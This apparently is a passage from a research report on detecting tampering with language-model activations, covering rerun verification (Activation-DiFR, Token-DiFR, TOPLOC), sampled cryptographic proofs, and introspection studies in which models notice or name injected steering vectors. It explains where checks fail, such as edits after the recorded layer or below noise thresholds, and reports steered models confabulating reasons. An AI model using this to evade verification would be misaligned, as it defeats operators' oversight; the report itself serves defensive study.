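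The expected distance also depends only on the length of the edit, not on how many coordinates it affects. If the service stored eight of the original coordinates instead, it would miss an edit to a single coordinate 99.8% of the time.

### Comparing only the output tokens

Token-DiFR, from the same study, needs no record of activations. Many inference engines choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed for that noise, it can repeat the choice. Each token the service produced is scored by how far its total falls below the highest total in the verifier's calculation, so the score is zero when both chose the same token.

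In most honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match. The trouble is that more than 95% often match even when something minor is wrong, and a matching token provides no evidence of a problem. Activations can differ even when the token is the same, so Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

| Alteration | Activation-DiFR | Token-DiFR |
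|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.985 with 2 tokens, 1.000 with 4 | 0.977 with 300 tokens, 1.000 with 1,000 |
| Attention's stored values in 8 bits | 0.929 with 8 tokens, 0.998 with 16 | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens, 1.000 with 10,000 |
| Wrong random seed | 0.506 with 16 tokens | 0.998 with 100 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.507 with 16 tokens | 0.498 with 10,000 tokens |

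The figures are AUROCs computed only over false positive rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The study's headline result, an AUROC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights using two tokens, covers all false positive rates. The study also trained its classifiers on examples of each alteration, whereas a defender facing an unknown edit can set a threshold only from honest runs.

Activation-DiFR can't detect a wrong seed because the verifier reads the finished text, and the activations are the same however the service chose the tokens. Matching fingerprints therefore show that the text would produce these activations in the trusted model, but not that the trusted model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high. The conference version of *DiFR* notes that an operator can check any logged request later if the seed is on record.

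Detection here also depends on how the token scores are pooled. In one test on the same model, a simulated bug made the service choose at random between the two most likely tokens, but only 1% of the time. Averaging the token scores failed to detect the bug, but setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging gave perfect detection with 10,000 tokens. This fits the theory of sparse signals, since most of the scores in a plain average contain only noise.

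### Storage and hardware

The table below gives the storage needed to detect 8-bit attention values with an AUROC of at least 0.999, again counting only false positive rates below 1%. The verifier had 32 tokens to work with and could store fingerprints for only some of them:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 |
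| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types | 7.25 | 32 |

Using different GPUs for Qwen increased Activation-DiFR's storage about 26-fold. In this model, a tiny rounding difference can change which weights process a token, but Karvonen and colleagues were unsure whether this or the software caused the extra variation. Changing the inference engine had an even larger effect. About 99.9% of Qwen's tokens matched when the engine and hardware were the same as the verifier's, but only about 95% matched with another engine.

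A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, sending each 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Two services behaved much as advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference.

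### Would a rerun detect a small steering vector?

Nobody seems to have tested whether recomputing the same input exposes tampering with activations. Karvonen and colleagues altered numerical precision, seeds and sampling settings, and Ong and colleagues changed models, prompts and precision. Baser and colleagues came closest, by injecting random noise into models. TOPLOC was noticeably worse at detecting this noise than at detecting added instructions, and the median detection rate of Baser and colleagues' own method was 12% better than TOPLOC's.

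The earlier assumptions allow a rough prediction. With 4,096 coordinates, numerical noise of 0.01 and an edit in an unknown direction, these are the smallest changes that a verifier would detect 90% of the time at a 1% false positive rate:

| What the verifier compares | Length of edit |
|---|---|
| One token, no clean copy | 18.4 |
| One token, all coordinates | 0.18 |
| One token, 32-number fingerprint | 0.7 |
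| 100 tokens, pooling their squared distances | 0.2 |
| 100 tokens, averaging the differences first | 0.07 |

The last two rows use 32-number fingerprints and assume that the edit adds the same vector at every token. Averaging the differences before measuring their length works better because the noise partly cancels while the edit doesn't. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* describes a similar calculation on models trained further on a narrow topic. It averages the differences between the original and the retrained model over 10,000 samples of unrelated text, using only the first five tokens of each. An AI agent could work out the purpose of the training from these averages.

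By comparison, the 20° rotation that made Gemma-2-9B write about a woman had a length of about 21 on the same scale. If the noise estimate is roughly right, a rerun could detect edits about a hundred times smaller than that. Even if the noise were ten times higher, a rerun could still detect edits much smaller than this rotation.

Later layers could reduce the margin. If an edit enters at layer 16 of 32 and each later layer removes 10% of it, only 19% is left at the end. The edit of length 6.4 would shrink to about 1.2, which is still detectable in this calculation, but stronger damping could hide a smaller one. Baser and colleagues' method avoids this by having the service commit to its residual stream after every layer with a short cryptographic tag that can't be changed later. The verifier then recomputes selected entries from the values that feed into them, so it can detect an edit at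 the layer where the edit enters. The method detected 96% of alterations overall, but it can miss a change in a layer it doesn't check.

### What a matching rerun leaves open

A rerun can't expose a backdoor in the trusted weights because it reproduces the backdoor's effects exactly. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note a similar limit in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Their separate verification server looks for stolen weights hidden in a service's answers, but it offers no protection if leaking them is the model's intended behaviour.

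The comparison also can't detect changes made after the recorded layer. If the service records layer 20 and an edit enters at layer 25, the fingerprints match. Recording the final layer solves this, but the effects of earlier edits may be damped by the time they reach it. The log must be trustworthy too, because a verifier that receives an altered prompt will reproduce the activations for that prompt.

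Recomputing also requires having the weights and paying for the rerun. Customers of a closed model can't do this themselves, but the company that runs it can. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides the weights from the customer. The enclave checks that nobody has altered the recorded data and that the recomputed values agree within a tolerance. Customers can check selected blocks of the computation instead of all of it.

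Cryptographic proofs can remove the need for a rerun, but full proofs are very slow. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. Newer methods check only samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes checking random paths through the recorded activations, because discrepancies usually appeared only in late layers and checking single random values would often miss them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with 70 billion parameters. When several requests share one proof, the verifier also has to check which answer belongs to which prompt.

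Operators can use less compute by rerunning only some requests. Suppose a service with a million requests a day reruns 1% of them at random. It will rerun about ten tampered requests a day if 1 request in 1,000 is tampered with, but only about one every ten days if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

A monitor can choose the requests more efficiently. Min and colleagues' monitor flagged 15% of ordinary traffic on some models. Rerunning that share would add about 3% to 5% to the cost of generation, assuming that a rerun costs a fifth to a third as much as the original. But a 1% false positive rate in the rerun would still leave about 1,500 false alarms a day. Stricter thresholds need a lot of calibration data, because the noise in untampered runs has a long tail. In Karvonen and colleagues' reference runs of Llama 3.1 8B, at least 99% of Token-DiFR scores were effectively zero, but about 1 in 100,000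 was above 4.

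## Can a model notice that its own activations have been changed?

Recomputing a request requires a second machine and a trusted copy of the weights. The model answering the request already has access to evidence of tampering, because every layer reads the residual stream. An edit that changes what later layers compute might also change the model's answer when someone asks whether anything is wrong.

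Researchers usually call this introspection. For a defender, what matters is whether the model's answers depend reliably on the tampering, whatever that implies about its inner life. Four abilities are involved, and a model can have one without the others:

- **Noticing** is reporting that something has changed.
- **Locating** is reporting where, such as in which sentence.
- **Naming** is reporting what the change represents.
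- **Resisting** is answering as if the change had not happened.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The best-known experiment is by Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average for other words. The difference is a steering vector for that concept.
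2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and will do so in about half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a steered model often starts writing about the concept anyway, and could then infer the injection from its own text.

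Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials. (Both are 2025 models, now several versions old.) None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though their actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants trained to avoid refusals did raise many false alarms.

The 20% rate was measured at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength, 2 times the concept vector. A defender can't choose where a tamperer makes an edit, so the rate in practice could be lower.

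If the tampering lasts, an operator could ask the model about it repeatedly. If each question had an independent 20% chance of success, ten questions would detect the tampering 89% of the time. But success varied with the concept, so a model that misses a vector once may well miss it every time. And if the false positive rate were really 3%, ten questions would produce at least one false alarm on a clean model 26% of the time.

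The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injection. A model that has not been warned about tampering is therefore unlikely to report it.

Random vectors were much harder to notice than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. This fits the earlier evidence that models resist changes in random directions more than changes towards a concept.

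An edit can also make a model's self-report wrong. In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model was asked what word came to mind, and the experimenter replaced its answer with a random word. When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. If the experimenter had also added a vector for that word to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence that activations have not been changed.

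### Does an injection just push the model towards "yes"?

A model normally answers "no" when asked about injected thoughts. If an injection makes "yes" more likely on any question, the model will seem to detect the injection. The injected vector is also still active as the model continues writing, so the model may name the concept simply because the vector makes that word more likely.

Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post that repeats the experiment on 14 open models, argues that this check is too weak because models are so sure of their answers to some questions that even a large push toward "yes" wouldn't change them.

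For example, suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 3 relative to "no", whatever the question. If "yes" starts 10 below "no", as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to detect in a few hundred trials. If "yes" starts 3 below "no", the probability rises from 5% to 50%. Comparing the logits directly avoids this problem.

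Hahami and colleagues injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, and asked it about injected thoughts and about unrelated topics. They scaled each vector to length one before multiplying it by the injection strength. A vector of strength 5 at the first layer raised "yes" by 3.19 logits on the question about injected thoughts. After correcting for the model's initial preference for "no", this looked like a detection accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injections raised "yes" by 3.22 logits on the unrelated questions. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999, so the increase on the question about injected thoughts was not evidence of detection.

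Results from the 14 open models were more mixed. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question only 0.01 logits further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions, but the difference in individual models ranged from +4.1 to −2.8 logits.

The post also describes a mismatch test, which asks about one concept while injecting another. The models were no more likely to report a thought about oceans when the vector was for oceans than when it was for masquerades. Injections also often moved confident "yes" answers towards "no", so they may make the model's answers less confident in general rather than push them towards "yes".

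These results undermine yes-or-no detection in many open models, but they leave the question open for Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject vectors into it. Lindsey addressed a related worry, that the model says "yes" because that answer lets it mention the concept. When Opus 4.1 could also talk about any concept after answering "no", it still detected 18% of injections.

### A signal that the answer hides

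In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, could detect a concept vector that had already been removed from its activations. They used a short conversation with fixed text. While the model processed the first exchange, they added the vector at strength 20 to layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then switched it off and asked the model whether it had detected anything. The only remaining evidence was the information that attention stores about earlier tokens.

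With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could have access to its earlier activations, and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's answer therefore left out information that was present a few layers earlier. An operator who can read activations could look for the signal in those earlier layers instead of relying on the answer.

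An equal push toward "yes" on every question can't explain the increase from 0.8% to 39.9%, which is about 4.4 logits. On questions of opinion, where "yes" started near 50% and a push would be easiest to see, the largest change was 8 percentage points, or about 0.3 logits.

A general loss of confidence also explains the results poorly. The gap between "yes" and "no" shrank by about 90% on the detection question. If it shrank that much on a factual question where it started at −10, the probability of "yes" would rise to about 30%, but on factual questions that probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The most troubling result is that the probability of "yes" rose by up to 26 percentage points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and under several prompts it rose more than on the detection question.

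An operator would have trouble choosing the right prompt. Across 24 combinations of question and background document, accuracy (the average of the accuracies with and without an injection) ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 84%. The best combination paired a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. But a model could answer that question from the injected concept's lingering effect on its activations, without recognising that anyone had interfered.

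Prompts didn't transfer between models either. The explanatory document that helped Qwen reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%.

The model also couldn't identify how the change had been made. Its accuracy was similar when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as further training of the weights. So an operator would still have to find out whether the cause was the serving software, an add-on or the weights.

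### Asking where instead of whether

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between sentences. Hahami and colleagues therefore showed Llama-3.1-8B ten short sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. They repeated this with the injection at each sentence in turn, so that a preference for certain numbers or sentences wouldn't help. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model was right 88% of the time when they injected a vector of strength 5 at layer 2, and 76% of the time at layer 3.

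In another test, researchers made injections of different strengths into two sentences, and the model picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could therefore compare the strengths of injections as well as detect them.

The model did no better than chance at locating injections made after layer 8, or at comparing the strengths of injections made after layer 10. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a late injection leaves too few layers to work out the answer. The scaling may also contribute, because the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of norm 5 is a larger relative change at layer 2 than at layer 20.

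This design leaves another loophole. An altered sentence might attract the model's answer whatever the question is, much as a word in bold attracts a reader's eye. Fornasiere and colleagues tested for that in their study of random changes. They altered one of two sentences in either of two ways, at every layer:

- **Dropout** sets each number to zero with some probability, the dropout rate, and scales up the rest to compensate.
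- **Gaussian noise** adds an independent random number to each one. Its strength is the standard deviation of those random numbers.

Researchers applied two kinds of change to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and asked eight models which sentence's activations had been altered. Neither kind of change points towards a concept, so neither can make a model name one. All eight models reached at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%.

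For the comprehension control, the researchers altered one of two sentences in the same way but asked an ordinary question, such as which sentence was about animals. The models' accuracy stayed above 95% until the changes became quite strong. If the alteration had simply made the models choose the altered sentence, they would have been right only half the time, because that sentence was the correct answer in half the trials.

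The table shows the range between the two thresholds. Below the first number in each pair, the change didn't affect which sentence the model picked. Above the second, the model got more than 5% of the easy questions wrong:

| Model | Dropout: noticeable above | Dropout: harmful above | Noise: noticeable above | Noise: harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 14% | 68% | 0.006 | 0.014 |
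| Llama3.1-8B | 6% | 46% | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10% | 52% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 26% | 66% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 54% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 52% | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The noise figures are in each model's own units, so they can't be compared between models. But every model has a range of strengths at which the change is noticeable and the model still answers simple questions correctly. Choosing the sentence about animals is much easier than most of what people ask models to do, and harder tasks might fail at lower strengths.

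Models were less reliable at noticing changes than at locating them. When shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been altered, no model said "yes" to more than 12.6% of unaltered sentences. At the top of the range, most said "yes" to at least 66% of sentences with dropout and 96% of those with noise. But Olmo3.1-32B rarely said "yes", even though it could locate the same changes well. A model can therefore have a usable signal of a change without reporting it, and having the model compare two sentences is one way to extract that signal.

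### How much does locating prove?

A model needs little self-knowledge to report a signal that is easy to read. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with those of a simple linear probe reading its activations. At the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, the researchers changed the activations for one of nine sentences by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation. They could repeat the test at different stages of training because the developers have published the model's intermediate versions.

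The model's activations contained the information needed to identify the altered sentence long before the model could report it. After 8.4 billion tokens, early in training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

The architecture itself spreads some evidence of a change to later tokens, even before any training, as expected from the design of the residual stream and attention. In a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In another test on random networks, with vectors eight times as long as a typical activation, traces of the change remained 256 tokens after the sentences ended.

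The probe was more accurate than the model's answers, and the gap widened when the injection moved from the first layer to layer 6, where the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. But the probe learned from 288 labelled examples of injections, while the model had none. A defender facing an unknown edit would also have no labelled examples, so the probe may not be the better detector in that case.

### Does altered text just seem odd?

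An injected vector might make the model treat a sentence as strange, as a misprint would. The model could then report that the sentence is strange without detecting that its activations had changed. A detector based on such reports would raise false alarms on text that really is strange, as did the monitors that flagged jailbreaks in models with no backdoor.

One version of this idea is that the model assigns a lower probability to an altered sentence and picks the less probable sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues formalised this in two ways and ruled out both for most of their models. The models could still be detecting another kind of oddness.

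*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a model must say whether an experimenter injected a thought, manipulated the prompt or did neither. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, models that could detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the text. A model that reports an injection may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether the hidden signal they found can be used to distinguish the two.

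Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly.

Models can sometimes identify which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. They had already turned the steering off, and the answer was a digit, so the vector couldn't simply make the right word more likely. With the best prompt, and reading the answer two layers before the end, they recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". However,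 the model could be using a lingering trace of the concept without recognising it as an intrusion.

Two of the models tested by Fornasiere and colleagues could name a change that did not represent a concept. Asked whether a sentence had undergone "masking" or "jitter", synonyms for dropout and noise, Qwen3-32B correctly identified noise up to 87% of the time. Its accuracy rose with the strength of both changes. None of the 50 other pairs of labels the researchers tried, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", gave the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt.

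An operator can start investigating a change even if the model doesn't name it, though a correct name would help by suggesting a direction to test for.

### Training a model to report steering

Instead of relying on whatever ability a model already has, Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injections. They used steering vectors for 500 concepts and tested the models on 121 others:

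| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In the main test, none of the trained models reported an injection in trials without one. However, Gemma's false positive rate was 4% to 6% in a separate test of injections at different tokens.

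The trained models recognised new concepts, but only when the vectors resembled those used in training. Gemma detected at least 64% of vectors made by other methods when their average cosine similarity to the training type was about 0.7 or more. When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9%, and it detected no random vectors.

That result is less surprising given that one-eighth of the training examples contained random vectors, with "no injection" as the correct answer. This rewarded the model for ignoring unfamiliar directions. The model learned something close to the test for an edit whose direction is known, which is sensitive to changes along certain directions but barely responds to others.

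The training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 74% to 51%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%. Scaling the weight changes down to 70% of their full size raised both scores to 67%, and Gemma still detected 77% of injections.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained a very small LoRA adapter that switches on only after the model has given its answer, so it can't make that answer worse. The adapter then reads the information stored during the conversation and answers a question about it.

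As a check, the researchers trained the adapter to identify whether they had added or subtracted a fixed random vector at the last token of Qwen3-14B's answer, two-thirds of the way through the model. They chose the sign at random, so the text contained no clue. The adapter learned to do this, so a model can be trained to report changes in a meaningless direction.

This was an easy version of the problem because the vector was the same in training and testing, and the adapter never had to recognise a clean case. An ideal detector that knows the direction can tell a positive change from a negative one when the change is only 1.8 standard deviations, half of the 3.6 calculated earlier, because these two cases are twice as far apart as a tampered case and a clean one.

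### Noticing doesn't bring resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that training Gemma to report steering made it easier to steer towards wrong answers, as noted earlier, although a model that detects an edit might be expected to correct for it. The same happened with the four other models they tested. The rate of wrong answers that the steering was meant to produce rose by 4 to 25 percentage points.

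This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent. At a strength of 32, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense, so they couldn't contain the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. Fluent wrong answers are worse for a defender because the text shows no sign of tampering.

Models sometimes recover without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers asked models to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and started again while the steering was still on. It restarted in 7.4% of nearly 4,900 answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. Four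 smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in the 7,892 answers without steering.

Restarts rose to 31.7% of answers and recoveries to 14.8% when Llama was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Training a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

The restarts seem to come mostly from the model reading its own text. An unsteered Llama given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same test. The unsteered model's corrections worked about 95% of the time, compared with about half the time for the steered model. So steering made the model worse at both noticing and fixing a bad answer.

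Having recent on-topic text to follow explains only part of why the model stays on topic after a correction. The researchers compared the model's continuation after a correction with its continuation from an on-topic passage of the same length, under the same steering. The improvement was about twice as large after a correction.

An operator could treat restarts as a sign of tampering, since they were absent from unsteered answers in this experiment. But this works only when the edit pushes the model visibly off course. A model steered towards a plausible wrong answer may not restart, because the answer has no obvious error to correct.

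### Most of the changes were not faint

Rubin and colleagues' main test used vectors four times as long as a typical activation. If OLMo's 5,120 coordinates were independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that would be a change of length 286 at every token of the sentence. By the earlier calculation, an outside monitor that didn't know the direction could detect a change as small as about 19 at a single token.

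The resistance experiment also used strong steering, set so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their vector at 22 layers and at every token of an exchange, so even a modest push can build up.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested weaker edits. Even after training, their Gemma model missed nearly half of the injections at a strength of 1 and all of them at 0.5. It therefore missed many edits about as large as an ordinary change of subject.

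The dropout experiments come closest to testing a faint signal. Dropout at rate p changes each number by a random amount whose standard deviation is √(p/(1 − p)) times the number's size. Qwen3.8-27B began to respond just above a rate of 1.2%, where this standard deviation is about 11% of the number's size. That is similar to the faint edit from the start of this report, which was a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. The other seven models began to respond at rates where the figure is between 25% and 75%.

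But those small changes occurred at every layer. In a model the size of OLMo, with 64 layers and two altered outputs per layer, each with 5,120 numbers, a 15-token sentence gives 2 × 64 × 5,120 × 15 = 9.8 million altered numbers. If these were independent and a monitor had an accurate measure of their normal variation, a chi-square test could detect random changes of about 4% of a standard deviation. Olmo3.1-32B began to locate the altered sentence only when the changes exceeded 59% of each number's size. Real activations are correlated, so the 4% figure is too optimistic, but the models' answers seem to reflect only a small part of the evidence that passes through their layers.

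## How does a model combine its own weak signals into a report?

When a model reports an injected vector, later layers must have turned the changes the vector caused into an answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced this process in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They found very many weak signals that together switch off a small number of features promoting the answer "No".

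They added a concept vector at layer 37, at an injection strength of 4 times the vector, and asked Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. Over 500 concepts with 100 trials each, the model reported an injection 38% of the time, and it never did so in clean trials. (That zero covers trials numbered 1 to 10. The words "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.)

Detection rates for individual concepts varied widely around the average. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, but it missed 63 concepts, including silk, mirrors and irony, in all 100 trials, so asking again would not help with those.

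### Features that hold the answer at "No"

To find the layers responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one block at a time with its average from clean runs. Doing this to the MLP block at layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any block. Replacing any single attention block made little difference.

They then examined the MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of a block that splits its computation into features. Each feature responds to some pattern and writes a fixed direction to the residual stream. These transcoders had about 262,000 features per layer.

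**Gate features** are the 200 features that push hardest towards "No". In ordinary text, the most important one is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". When the model answers the question about injected thoughts, this feature is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

**Evidence carriers** become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each responds to a preferred direction. Some respond to many concepts, and others are specific. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite". Most evidence carriers are in the first few layers after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

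The main tests either reset features to their clean values during an injection, or copied their values from an injected run into a clean one:

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the gates | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copy the gates into clean runs | 0% | At most 25.1% |
| Reset 441,000 carriers | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy all carriers into clean runs | 0% | About 10.5% |

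The paper calls resetting a gate "ablation", which can be confusing because the reset makes the gate active again. The model therefore goes back to answering "No".

Most detections therefore depend on suppressing the gates, but this alone reproduces only part of the effect. Resetting the gates mainly blocked the report and left much of the information about the concept intact. When the researchers started the answer with "Yes" and asked the model to name the concept, the reset lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting or copying the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect, so the injection seems to work by reducing the push towards "No" rather than by increasing the push towards "Yes".

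Each carrier is very weak. The researchers reset 441,000 of them, about 7% of all the transcoder features after the injection layer. Resetting just the strongest few reduced detection only slightly. The carriers affected the gates more clearly. Removing all the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activation during an injection, and removing just the top 5% raised it substantially. Removing features with only weak links to the gate barely changed its activation.

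Copying the carriers into a clean run might work poorly because the gates can also read the injected vector directly from the residual stream, and a clean run doesn't contain that vector. The transcoders are also approximations, so they may miss part of the signal.

An operator might learn more from the gates than from the model's answer. The main gate's activation correlated at −0.85 with injection strength, but only at −0.23 with whether the model reported the injection. Because the same gate also responds to ordinary uses of "no", a monitor would need to compare the gate's activation with its activation in runs of the same question without an injection.

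If an injection suppresses general-purpose "No" features, it might also weaken a "No" to unrelated questions. The gate tests can't rule this out because they used the question about injected thoughts.

### More than one "yes" direction

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model output "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this in three ways.

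They first divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it detected rarely, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. If only this direction mattered, exchanging the amount of it between the groups would reverse their detection rates, and exchanging everything else would change nothing. In fact, both exchanges had similar effects:

| Concepts | Unchanged | Exchange this direction | Exchange everything else |
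|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The researchers next tested opposite vectors. For two concepts A and B, they injected A − B in some trials and B − A in others. If a single direction controlled the answer, one vector would push the model towards "yes" and the other away from it. But the model detected both vectors in 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones.

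Carriers with opposite preferred directions would explain this. Suppose an edit moves the stream by x along some line. One carrier outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. A gate that starts at 5 and subtracts both outputs falls to 2 whether x is 3 or −3. A single carrier could not lower the gate in both cases, because it responds to only one direction.

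Finally, the researchers tried to predict each concept's detection rate. Here R² is the share of the variation between concepts that a prediction explains:

| What the prediction uses | R² |
|---|---|
| Position along the single direction | 0.309 |
| The whole concept vector | 0.444 |
| 4,500 features from later layers | 0.624 |

This is the weakest of the three results, because the later features are closer to the answer than the original vector and so should predict the answer better under almost any explanation. The experiment with opposite vectors is harder to explain away, but it rules out only a single linear direction, not every kind of general push towards "yes".

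The single direction still matters and seems to separate factual, concrete content from uncertainty. The evidence is that it promotes words such as "facts" one way and "confused" the other way. When the researchers moved gradually from the average rarely detected vector towards the average often-detected vector, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve, as it would for a detector with a threshold. The rate reached 50% slightly beyond the average often-detected vector.

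### What preference training adds

Models don't seem to gain this ability from their initial training on text. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of clean trials and about the same share of injected ones. The gate suppression pattern was also much weaker in this model.

The ability appears after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. Macar and colleagues followed OLMo-3.1-32B through its published training stages, then tried several kinds of further training on the version that had learned only from example answers. This table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points:

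| Version of OLMo | Difference |
|---|---|
| Official model trained on example answers | −11.5 |
| Official model after preference training | +9.8 |
| Further training on 5,000 preference pairs | +14.4 |
| The same pairs, with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same pairs, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Only the preferred answers, without comparisons | −13.5 |

(The scoring counted incoherent answers as misses, which may partly explain the negative figures.)

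The subject of the pairs mattered little. Training on multilingual pairs alone added 14.9 points, and training on mathematics pairs alone added 7.8. So the model probably doesn't learn about injections from descriptions of them. It is still unknown why comparing answers has this effect.

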